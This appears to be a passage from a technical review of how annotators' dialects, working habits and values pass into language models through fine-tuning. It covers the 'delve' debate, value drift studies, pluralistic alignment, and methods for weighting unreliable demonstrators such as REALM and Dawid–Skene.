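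Other comparisons identify some of the features that distinguish model writing from human writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "causing prices to rise", two to five times as often as people, and nouns built from other words, such as "reliance", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Base versions of Llama came closer to human writing than tuned ones. A base version of Llama 3.1 also matched human English best overall in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% when revising people's essays, which made the essays more formal and less personal.

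Chatbots differ in style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews written by six models formed six distinct clusters, and GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among those furthest from human reviews. The companies that make these models differ in their guidelines and training methods as well as their contractors, so we can't tell from the clusters alone which of these causes the differences in style.

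### "Delve" and African English

The most popular theory is that a chatbot gets its style from the contractors who helped train it. The theory spread in 2024, when the investor Paul Graham posted that he had noticed the word "delve" in an unsolicited pitch and taken it as a sign of AI. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) recounts that many of those who objected were Nigerians, for whom such words are ordinary. A 2024 *Guardian* column suggested that chatbots had picked the word up from the African workers who helped train them.

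Contractors can affect a model's vocabulary by writing demonstrations that contain certain words, or by rating answers the model has already produced. Raters can make a word common without ever using it themselves. Attributing a model's vocabulary to its contractors therefore requires evidence about either what they wrote or how they rated.

This explanation also depends on the words being more common in the contractors' English, and the evidence for that is thin. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts and that have become much more common in published abstracts. They searched for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of English from many countries, and found no country where they were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, too few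 to compare rare words reliably. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" in 5 of about 400,000 pairs of adjacent words in Nigerian English and 22 of 7 million in US English. That makes the word about four times as common in Nigerian English, but the estimate depends on only five pairs.

Chooi's main test uses a change in the workforce. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria lost access to Remotasks, an annotation platform run by the company Scale AI. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023 and released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so Nigerian contractors could have worked on the first but probably not the second. Chooi had both models answer the same prompts and compared how often they used each pair of adjacent words with samples of Nigerian and US writing. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance,

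$$D(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that have no word pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
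| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Tuning moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both the Nigerian and US English samples, although the paper concludes that it moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English. Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian sample than from the US one, and Llama 3.1 did the opposite, but the differences were only a few thousandths. Even before tuning, both models were closer to the Nigerian sample, although their training text was mostly American. This suggests that the samples differ in kinds of writing as well as in dialect, a problem Chooi acknowledges.

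Tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does, while tuned Llama 3.1 used more of them. This fits the theory, but new guidelines at Meta could have had the same effect. "Delve" appeared in 7 word pairs in tuned Llama 2's answers and 12 in a similar amount of text from tuned Llama 3.1, which counts against the theory, but Chooi draws no conclusion from such small counts. Whether Meta used Remotasks workers isn't public, though Chooi thinks it highly likely.

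The evidence about ChatGPT's contractors is no stronger. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), the Kenyan ChatGPT workers that *Time* magazine reported on reviewed and classified disturbing content. That work would have given them little opportunity to pass on vocabulary to the model.

### Do raters prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's, and forms of "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between paired abstracts with different numbers of such words. They excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for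 failing attention checks. The remaining raters preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their second analysis allows for some people and abstracts being unusual, and it implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. By that estimate, the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

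Even a real preference of this size would explain only part of the overuse. In the formula for preference training given earlier, a 52.4% preference puts the favoured version ahead by $\log(52.4/47.6)=0.096$. With $\lambda=0.1$, training would multiply the odds of that version over the other by about 2.6. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Raters also chose the version with more of these words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced".

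The experiment also had no raters from the United States or Britain, so it can't show that Africans like these words more than anyone else does. It doesn't cover "delve" either, because the researchers removed abstracts containing the most notorious words. In their 2024 study, 201 participants in India preferred abstracts that did not open with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

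### Rival explanations

Juzek and Ward suggest two explanations that don't involve dialect. Raters in a hurry, wherever they live, may take scholarly-sounding words as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, so models may be speeding up ordinary generational change.

Automatic scoring is another possible cause. Many developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use its scores to tune the chatbot. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. The researchers also reordered sentences to read "Y, not X" and kept the pairs whose two versions had identical quality scores. Three of the five reward models tested scored the "not X, but Y" version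 higher in 73% to 78% of these comparisons, excluding ties. Two language models acting as judges also favoured the construction, whether or not the context called for it. In open models, both SFT and preference training tended to make it more common.

African English can't directly explain why models overuse certain words in Mandarin. Models also overuse words with the same few meanings across languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news text with people's and found that a verb meaning "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of the languages. But *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that if models acquire their word preferences from mostly English tuning data, the words they overuse in other languages should be translations of the English ones. Contractors writing or rating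 in English could therefore still be the original source.

Ordinary pretraining text is a less likely source of the overuse, because base models use these words much less. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", so later training has reversed the overuse, and a current chatbot's vocabulary can't show what first caused it.

A direct experiment could settle most of this. A developer would hire writers in Nigeria, the United States and perhaps India, matched for age and education, and give them the same prompts, guidelines and time. It would fine-tune one copy of a base model on each group's answers, and other copies on each group's ratings of a fixed set of answers. It would also collect some of the writers' everyday writing, which is a better comparison than a national corpus. If the writers pass on their own English, each copy should move toward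 its group's everyday writing. If haste or the guidelines are responsible, all the copies should overuse much the same words, and changing the time limit or the guidelines should change the overuse. Until someone runs this experiment, there is good evidence that tuning creates the chatbot style but little that the style is African.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Contractors may submit text written by a language model instead of writing in their own style. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program trained to spot ChatGPT's summaries. The study covered only a few dozen people on one task, so the share elsewhere could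 be quite different.

Such a pool is much more uniform than its headcount suggests. Suppose 100 writers contribute equally to a data set, but 40 of them paste in answers from the same chatbot. If we count the chatbot as one author with 40% of the data, the effective number of authors is

$$\frac{1}{0.4^2+60\times 0.01^2}\approx 6$$

A model trained on this data would learn the chatbot's style better than any one person's. It might then overuse "delve" because an earlier model did, whatever kind of English its contractors speak. Anyone who runs the experiment with Nigerian, American and Indian writers would have to watch how they work, or all the groups could submit text from the same chatbot.

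## Whose values the model learns

Annotators can pass on their values to a model the same way they pass on their writing habits, through the answers they write. To trace a model's opinions back to its annotators, a researcher would need to know who they were and how much they disagreed. Developers have rarely published either.

### The InstructGPT contractors

The best-documented pool is an early one, which produced the data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. The researchers found about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI. To screen candidates, they asked them to flag text that could provoke strong negative feelings, rank model answers by quality, write answers to a few delicate prompts, and say for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement with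 the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 on the written answers, which the researchers graded.

This screening favoured people whose judgement matched the researchers', so the contractors may have differed from one another less than their backgrounds suggest. In a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree.

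Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when they compared the same model outputs. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. So screening contractors for agreement with the researchers did not make them agree more with one another.

Two people who pick between two answers at random agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Ignoring ties, it could mean that the contractors split about 84 to 16 on every comparison, or that they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. For cost reasons, most comparisons had only one labeller, so most of the data can't show where people disagreed.

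These rates also measure how people judge answers, not what they would write. Two contractors might both prefer a clear yes to a rambling no, then write opposite answers. Few of the comparisons had much to do with values. About 8% of their training prompts asked for opinionated content and 1% asked for a moral judgement, so the overall agreement rate could stay high even if the contractors were deeply divided on moral questions. Among the prompts for written demonstrations, about 9% asked for opinionated content and 0.3% for a moral judgement.

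Annotators who share principles can still disagree about which matters most. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One annotator may prefer the most accurate answer, another the one that sends the user to a doctor, and a third the one that causes the least anxiety. In two public data sets of comparisons, the paper found that annotators had a great deal of latitude to decide which principle mattered most, and frequently used it arbitrarily.

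Contractors, researchers and customers could all influence InstructGPT's values. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and suspected that this was partly why the models hedged on simple questions. Customers supplied some of the prompts, and the first people on the waiting list to become customers were OpenAI employees.

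Later annotator pools are harder to describe. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed three years of public documents on the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Developers mostly explained how annotators gave feedback, but said little about how they chose and trained the annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. More recent documents also tended not to disclose how developers collected human feedback.

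### When a model acquires its opinions

Researchers can avoid the secrecy by training models themselves on public data. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion). They fine-tuned each on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and tested the models repeatedly during training.

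Their test questions came from PRISM, a data set that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It contains about 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects from people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues grouped the prompts by subject, kept 11 topics on which people clearly hold different values, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and sampled 50 questions on each. Each model answered all 550 questions five times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over all the answers on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

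The table shows how SFT changed the smaller Llama model's average stance on immigration, alongside the most common stance in training examples related to the 11 topics.

| Training set | Source of the answers | Most common stance in the data | Change in the model on immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 | Neutral, 72% | Neutral +0.38 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model | Support, 67% | Support +0.15, neutral +0.01 |

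The changes came early. On WildChat, the share of neutral responses neared its peak within the first 9% of training. The other models and topics showed the same general pattern. A model's stance therefore depended heavily on which data set it learned from, even though neither data set was meant to teach opinions.

Preference training afterwards changed the model's stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common methods on two public sets of comparisons and describe the changes as minimal. That description fits abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but on climate change one method raised support for action by 0.27 and another by 0.20.

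The data seems to be the main reason, because the preferred and rejected answers in both sets of comparisons usually took much the same stance and differed in things like tone and length. So the researchers had a model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and trained on those. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred and raised opposition by 0.46 when the opposing answers were. PPO, an older method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, still had little effect at the standard settings.

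This is good evidence that demonstrations can set a model's opinions and that training on ordinary preference data often doesn't change them. But it is weak evidence about what a model learns from a pool of human writers, because models wrote the answers in both training sets. Much of WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5 declining to take a position. Of 500 sampled neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

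### What an average stance can't show

Averaging over questions also hides whether a model gives the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. An average of 60% support and 40% opposition could come from a model that varies its answer to each question, or from one that has memorised a single answer to each. The figure averages GPT-4o's probabilities rather than counting its classifications, so it could also come from ambiguous answers that GPT-4o could not classify confidently.

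To tell these cases apart in the advice example, we can set a model's temperature to 1 and sample 100 answers to one question about leaving a job, then do the same with nine similar questions.

| What the model does | One question, 100 times | Average over ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes the writers' answers | About 60 yes, 40 no | 60% yes, 40% no |
| Has a fixed answer to each question | 100 yes or 100 no | 60% yes, 40% no |
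| Always says yes | 100 yes | 100% yes |
| Always stays neutral | 100 neutral | 100% neutral |

The first two models look identical in the right-hand column. To separate them, let $q_j$ be the share of firm answers to question $j$ that say yes, and $\bar q$ the average share. The total variation then has two parts:

$$\bar q(1-\bar q)=\mathbb{E}\big[q_j(1-q_j)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(q_j)$$

The first part is variation between answers to the same question, and the second is variation between questions. All 0.24 is in the first part for the model that mixes, and in the second for the model with fixed answers. Bhatia and colleagues' five answers per question would be enough for a rough estimate, although sampling at a temperature of 0.7, as they did, would make the models look more fixed than they are.

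A full test also needs human answers for comparison. Ten contractors could each answer the same 200 value-laden prompts, without seeing one another's work or using a chatbot. The resulting 2,000 answers would number less than a sixth of the prompts Ouyang and colleagues used for demonstrations. One copy of a base model would train on all ten answers to half the prompts, and another on one answer to each of those prompts. The researchers would then sample both copies 100 times on every prompt, including those left out of training. If a model's true share of yes answers were 60%, the estimate from 100 samples would have a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to distinguish mixing from a constant yes. The researchers should count refusals separately from balanced answers, because a balanced answer helps the user more by giving the arguments on both sides.

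### Training on two groups' opinions

The closest existing experiment uses multiple-choice questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions whose most common answer differs between two groups, such as 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They reworded about half the questions 25 ways each and fine-tuned three base models on the reworded versions. They varied the share of examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points.

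After SFT, the majority group's share of a model's answers was on average 13 to 17 points higher than its share of the training examples. But the researchers recorded only the model's most likely answer to each question, which has the same effect as a temperature near 0, so the result is not clear evidence against mixing.

We can estimate how much exaggeration this scoring would produce on its own. Suppose 60% of the examples give the Democratic answer, spread at random over the wordings. That answer will be the more common one among a question's 25 wordings about 85% of the time, so a model that reproduced each question's proportions exactly would score about 85%, an exaggeration of 25 points. The average exaggeration over all the unbalanced mixtures in the experiment would be about 21 points, more than Liu and colleagues observed.

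They report that the exaggeration remains when they use the model's full probabilities instead of its most likely answer. That check measures how close the probabilities are to each group's survey responses, not whether an answer in 60% of the examples gets a probability of 60%. Another measurement fits mixing well. After SFT on one group's answers alone, the models were almost certain of their choices, but with a balanced set their confidence fell below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exaggeration largely disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. If the researchers sampled that reasoning, each sample may have taken one group's side at random, so the final answers followed the proportions in the data.

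So the experiment is compatible with Skobelev and colleagues' survey results, but the exaggeration still affects users if a product always gives the most likely answer.

On questions outside the training set, the models also leaned toward whichever group supplied more of the examples, though usually less strongly than the data did. A model trained on a pool's views about some subjects may therefore express related views that nobody in the pool wrote down.

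Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a political leaning from Llama 3.1. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture worked for every starting model. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little, which fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that opinions from SFT tend to persist.

The leanings also passed to other models through answers to unrelated questions. Tuned models answered 5,000 questions from each of three task sets, one of them mathematics problems, and smaller models trained on those answers. In every combination tested, the smaller model agreed with a group more when the tuned model leaned toward that group than when it leaned the other way. Since models now write many demonstrations, annotators' values could influence a model that has never trained on anything they wrote.

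### Comparing models with the public

When researchers don't have the annotators' own answers, they usually compare a model's answers with those of survey respondents. Santurkar and colleagues set this pattern in 2023 with OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Liu and colleagues took their questions from OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models matched the distribution of the public's answers more closely than tuned models did.

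By 2025, differences in how well models matched demographic groups could look quite small. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had five models state how answers to OpinionQA questions would be distributed. The average match was 85.1 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those over 65. It was 83.8 for college graduates and 82.3 for people who had only finished high school. One small model accounts for much of the age gap. Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 for the younger group and 92.1 for the older one.

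However, a model can describe public opinion accurately and still give a much narrower range of answers itself. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 59 economic questions. Models answered in their own words as if they were survey participants in one task, and estimated what percentage of people would choose each option in the other. The table gives the average distance from the real responses, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

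| Model | Answers as participants, base | Answers as participants, tuned | Estimates, base | Estimates, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Splitting the answers evenly among the options would give a distance of 0.271. The tuned models did much worse than this when answering as participants, even at a temperature of 1.5, yet two of the three gave better estimates than their base models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates, with a distance of 0.142. So tuning can leave a model's knowledge of other opinions intact while making it much less likely to express them. When answering as participants, the base models did about as well as an even split on this measure, but clearly better than an even split on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

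The user's language matters too. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with the World Values Survey and found that prompting a model in the language of a country's questionnaire moved its answers toward that country's opinions, and did so better than existing steering methods. The same model may therefore express different values in Spanish and in Japanese, and an English-only survey would not detect the difference.

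None of these studies shows whether a model has the values of its annotators. InstructGPT's contractors were younger and more educated than the American public, and most were not American, so a model could match their views perfectly and still answer a Pew survey very differently from the American public.

### What to do with a divided pool

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what a model should do when its annotators disagree. Sorensen and colleagues' *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to represent diverse views. A distributional model gives each answer as often as some population does. An Overton model, named after the range of views a society treats as acceptable (the Overton window), presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked.

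Mixing produces distributional pluralism if the pool of demonstrators is the population to be matched. This preserves minority views and suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it leaves the advice any one person gets to chance. Someone also has to choose the population. The forty contractors who passed OpenAI's screening do not obviously represent the users, and matching the public would give more weight to widespread prejudices than many developers would accept.

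Overton pluralism avoids the lottery by giving every user the case for each side. Tuned models estimate public opinion fairly well, which suggests that many already have enough information to write such replies. The difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable without silencing people or giving weak positions undeserved standing. Some users also want a recommendation rather than a survey, and a model booking a flight or approving a payment has to choose one action. For personal advice, Overton pluralism still seems the best default of the three, as long as the model will recommend one option when the user asks.

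Steerable pluralism lets people with different values use the same model. Ouyang and colleagues suggested something similar because they thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone. But a model still needs a default perspective for users who don't state one, and if it always adopts the user's outlook, its answers may never challenge that outlook.

Steering can also exaggerate a group's views. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked tuned models to answer as members of political, religious and income groups, the differences between groups were about twice as large as in the real survey. Some training methods encourage this. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) builds training data for each of 13 groups by ranking the group's most common answer above all others. If 52% of a group would tell someone to quit and 48% would tell them to stay, a model trained that way learns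 to answer "quit" for the whole group.

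## When the differences are errors: weighting and filtering demonstrators

Some disagreements between demonstrators are mistakes. If a comment calls another user an idiot and one annotator marks it as harmless, she has probably misread it or pressed the wrong button. One family of training methods is based on the assumption that every situation has one right way to behave and that some demonstrators stray from it more than others. The aim is to learn more from careful demonstrators than from careless ones, usually without an answer key to tell them apart. The assumption is reasonable for spotting insults or putting a nut on a peg, but much less so for giving advice about leaving a job.

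### Expertise as a blend with random action

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, treat each demonstrator as someone who follows the right policy $\pi^*$ some of the time and otherwise acts at random:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $\rho_i(s)$ is demonstrator $i$'s expertise, between 0 and 1. Expertise can vary with the situation, so one person can be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. For continuous actions, low expertise widens the bell curves of a Gaussian mixture instead. Training fits the policy and the expertise scores together by minimising log loss. This requires a label for who gave each demonstration, but no ratings of their expertise.

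In a simulated grid world with moving obstacles, one of the ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. The method earned an average reward of 0.91, against 0.18 for behavioural cloning. Cloning reached only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent, so bad demonstrations don't explain the whole gap. On RoboMimic's square nut task, the method averaged 66.4% success across seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for the policy with memory. With all six operators, both scored 78.0%.

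Demonstrations don't always reveal whether variety is a mistake. Suppose every driver goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. The right policy could be that same mixture, with everyone having an expertise of 1, or it could be always to go left, with everyone having an expertise of 0.2, since $0.2+0.8\times 0.5=0.6$. Both explanations fit the data equally well. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can rule out the wrong explanation under certain conditions, which include already knowing which skills each situation requires.

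### REALM: the same idea for language models

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, adapt this method to fine-tuning language models on labels:

1. The prompt lists the $K$ possible answers as lettered options, and the model gives each letter a probability $p_\theta(y)$.
2. Each annotator $i$ has one expertise score, $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1.
3. The probability that annotator $i$ gives label $y$ is a blend of the model's prediction and a random guess, $\beta_i\,p_\theta(y)+(1-\beta_i)/K$.
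4. Training minimises the log loss of this blend, adjusting the model and the expertise scores together.

The scores affect how much each label counts during training, but the model never receives an annotator's identity as an input. The developer discards the scores after training.

To see how much a label counts, differentiate the loss with respect to the model's parameters:

$$-\nabla_\theta\log\!\Big(\beta p_\theta+\tfrac{1-\beta}{K}\Big)=-\,\frac{\beta p_\theta}{\beta p_\theta+(1-\beta)/K}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$$

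This is the gradient of ordinary log loss multiplied by a weight. By Bayes' rule, the weight is the probability that the label came from the model's prediction rather than a guess. With four options and a model probability of 0.1, an annotator with expertise 0.9 gets a weight of $0.09/(0.09+0.025)=0.78$. With expertise 0.1, the weight is $0.01/(0.01+0.225)=0.04$.

| Model's probability for the label | Weight, expertise 0.9 | Weight, expertise 0.1 |
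|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

So a label to which the model assigns a very low probability counts for little, even if it comes from a good annotator. Differentiating the same formula with respect to $\beta$ shows that a label raises its annotator's expertise score if the model gives the label a probability above $1/K$, and lowers the score otherwise. Annotators therefore gain influence by agreeing with the model, which learns most from the annotators with high scores.

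### How well REALM works

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 on three data sets of real crowd labels. Two contain Wikipedia comments, labelled for personal attacks or toxicity, and the third contains sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. REALM was the most accurate method in all 12 configurations, by 2.9 points on average over the best alternative. The lead averaged 4.2 points when each item had one label, but only 1.6 when the researchers kept every label and could use methods that combine them. These are the results for the smaller model with every label kept:

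| Data set | REALM | Ordinary fine-tuning | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 93.5% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% |
| Toxicity | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% |
| Film reviews | 89.3% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Emotions (control) | 61.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% |

Each pool contained only the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which makes the good and bad workers unusually easy to tell apart. On the fourth data set, where trained raters of similar quality labelled emotions, all the methods were about equally accurate. An ordinary crowd probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

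REALM also beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations with simulated annotators, by 5.0 points on average. Seven of the ten exceptions involved PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with three options. All seven came from a test in which each annotator made mistakes by choosing the option a fixed number of places along the list from the right answer. With only three options, the paper's formula brought one annotator all the way round to the right answer, so that annotator was never wrong and ordinary fine-tuning had much better labels than the researchers intended. The paper instead attributes the PubMedQA exceptions to the dataset's small size.

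The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, so the size of the benefit for a current chatbot is unknown. A more basic limit is that REALM needs a fixed list of labels, because it uses the probability of a random guess. That probability is 1/4 with four answer choices, but nobody can say what it would be when any written answer is possible. REALM therefore can't yet weight the written answers that make up most supervised fine-tuning sets.

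### Majority vote and Dawid–Skene

Majority vote picks the most common label before training, much as a low temperature picks the most common answer after training. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority vote implicitly treats annotators as equally reliable and independent of one another.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene dropped the first assumption in 1979. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true answer. A moderator who flags nearly everything rarely misses an attack, so her "harmless" label is much stronger evidence than her "attack" label. The usual procedure starts by guessing every answer, for example by majority vote. It then estimates the confusion matrices from those answers, uses the matrices to revise the answers, and repeats both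 steps until little changes.

One reliable annotator can then outvote two weak ones. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand. An annotator who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are right 60% of the time say no. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of yes are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2=4$$

so yes has a probability of 80%.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares majority vote with Dawid–Skene in a simulation with twelve annotators and three labels per item. With five expert annotators and seven mediocre ones, majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. The gap was larger, 79.4% to 88.1%, in a test where the annotators' errors depended on the true category. Unlike a vote count, the confusion matrices in Dawid–Skene can represent such errors.

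Both methods need several labels for each item. With only one, majority vote returns that label, and Dawid–Skene can't estimate annotators' reliability because no two of them have labelled the same item. REALM can still work because the model generalises between similar items, so an annotator whose labels don't fit everyone else's gets a low score. The two older methods also fix one label per item before fine-tuning begins. In one of Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulated tests, Dawid–Skene at first did better than REALM on four of five data sets. After ten times as much training, REALM did better on four, because the model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels had begun to memorise the remaining errors.

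### Filtering robot demonstrations

Robot researchers can compare a new demonstration with a policy they already trust. Gandhi and colleagues train a base policy, an ensemble of five networks, on one proficient operator's demonstrations. For each new situation and action they measure two things: the squared error $e$ between the ensemble's prediction and the new action, and the novelty $n$ of the situation, which is how much the five networks' predictions differ. The compatibility score is

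$$M=\begin{cases}1-\min(e/\lambda,\,1) & \text{if } n<\eta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers set the thresholds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ using a few demonstrations already known to be compatible or incompatible. The score is low only when the new operator acts differently from the base policy in a familiar situation. In an unfamiliar situation, any action counts as compatible because the base policy is very uncertain there.

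On the square nut task, adding a second operator's demonstrations had lowered success to 27.3%. Filtering them raised it to 37.3%, almost the base policy's level. Filtering did not always restore performance. On a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, the base policy succeeded 24.7% of the time, but adding either of two operators' filtered demonstrations reduced success to 12% or lower.

Guiding people while they demonstrated worked better than filtering afterwards. Gandhi and colleagues showed new users examples from the base operator, marked incompatible actions in red as they happened, and rejected demonstrations with too many of them.

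| Task | Base policy | With unguided demonstrations | With unguided demonstrations, filtered | With guided demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in drawer | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Egg onto plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | Not reported | 85% |

The hammer and egg studies had only four users each, and everyone gave the unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The round nut study assigned 16 people to the two conditions at random and found a smaller gain.

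All these tests treat the base operator's method as the right one. In the paper's example, if the base operator pours cereal before milk, the system steers every later user toward that order, including those who prefer to pour the milk first.

### Changing the demonstrations

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, keep every demonstration but let the policy depart from it slightly. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that the demonstrator may have meant any action within a distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one. Call that set of nearby actions $C$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy restricted to $C$ and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, the loss for each demonstration simplifies to

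$$H(\hat\pi)-\log \pi_\theta(C\mid s)$$

The second term is small when the policy puts most of its probability inside $C$. The first term, the entropy of $\hat\pi$, is small when the policy is nearly certain which action in $C$ to take. Minimizing both terms favours a definite action close to the demonstrated one. A neural network tends to act similarly in similar situations, so its policy is usually smoother than the demonstrations. When $\Delta=0$, the method is ordinary behavioural cloning.

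Twenty people each spent two minutes steering a robot arm to hit an air hockey puck, sometimes missing. Trained on samples of their pooled data, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than behavioural cloning and two methods that weight demonstrations. One of the weighting methods was a simplified version of Beliaev and colleagues' method that ran without information about who had given each demonstration, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better when identities are available.

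Sagheb and Losey concede that the method struggles when several behaviours are valid. They expect a policy trained on drivers who pass an obstacle on either side to collapse to one side, because the loss penalises entropy. A large radius could be worse. If $\Delta$ is slightly more than 1, driving straight ahead is within $\Delta$ of both −1 and +1, so a policy that confidently hits the obstacle has the lowest possible loss. The recommended radius of 0.2 to 0.5 avoids this in the driving example, but two modes less than $2\Delta$ apart could still be averaged.

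### When the minority is right

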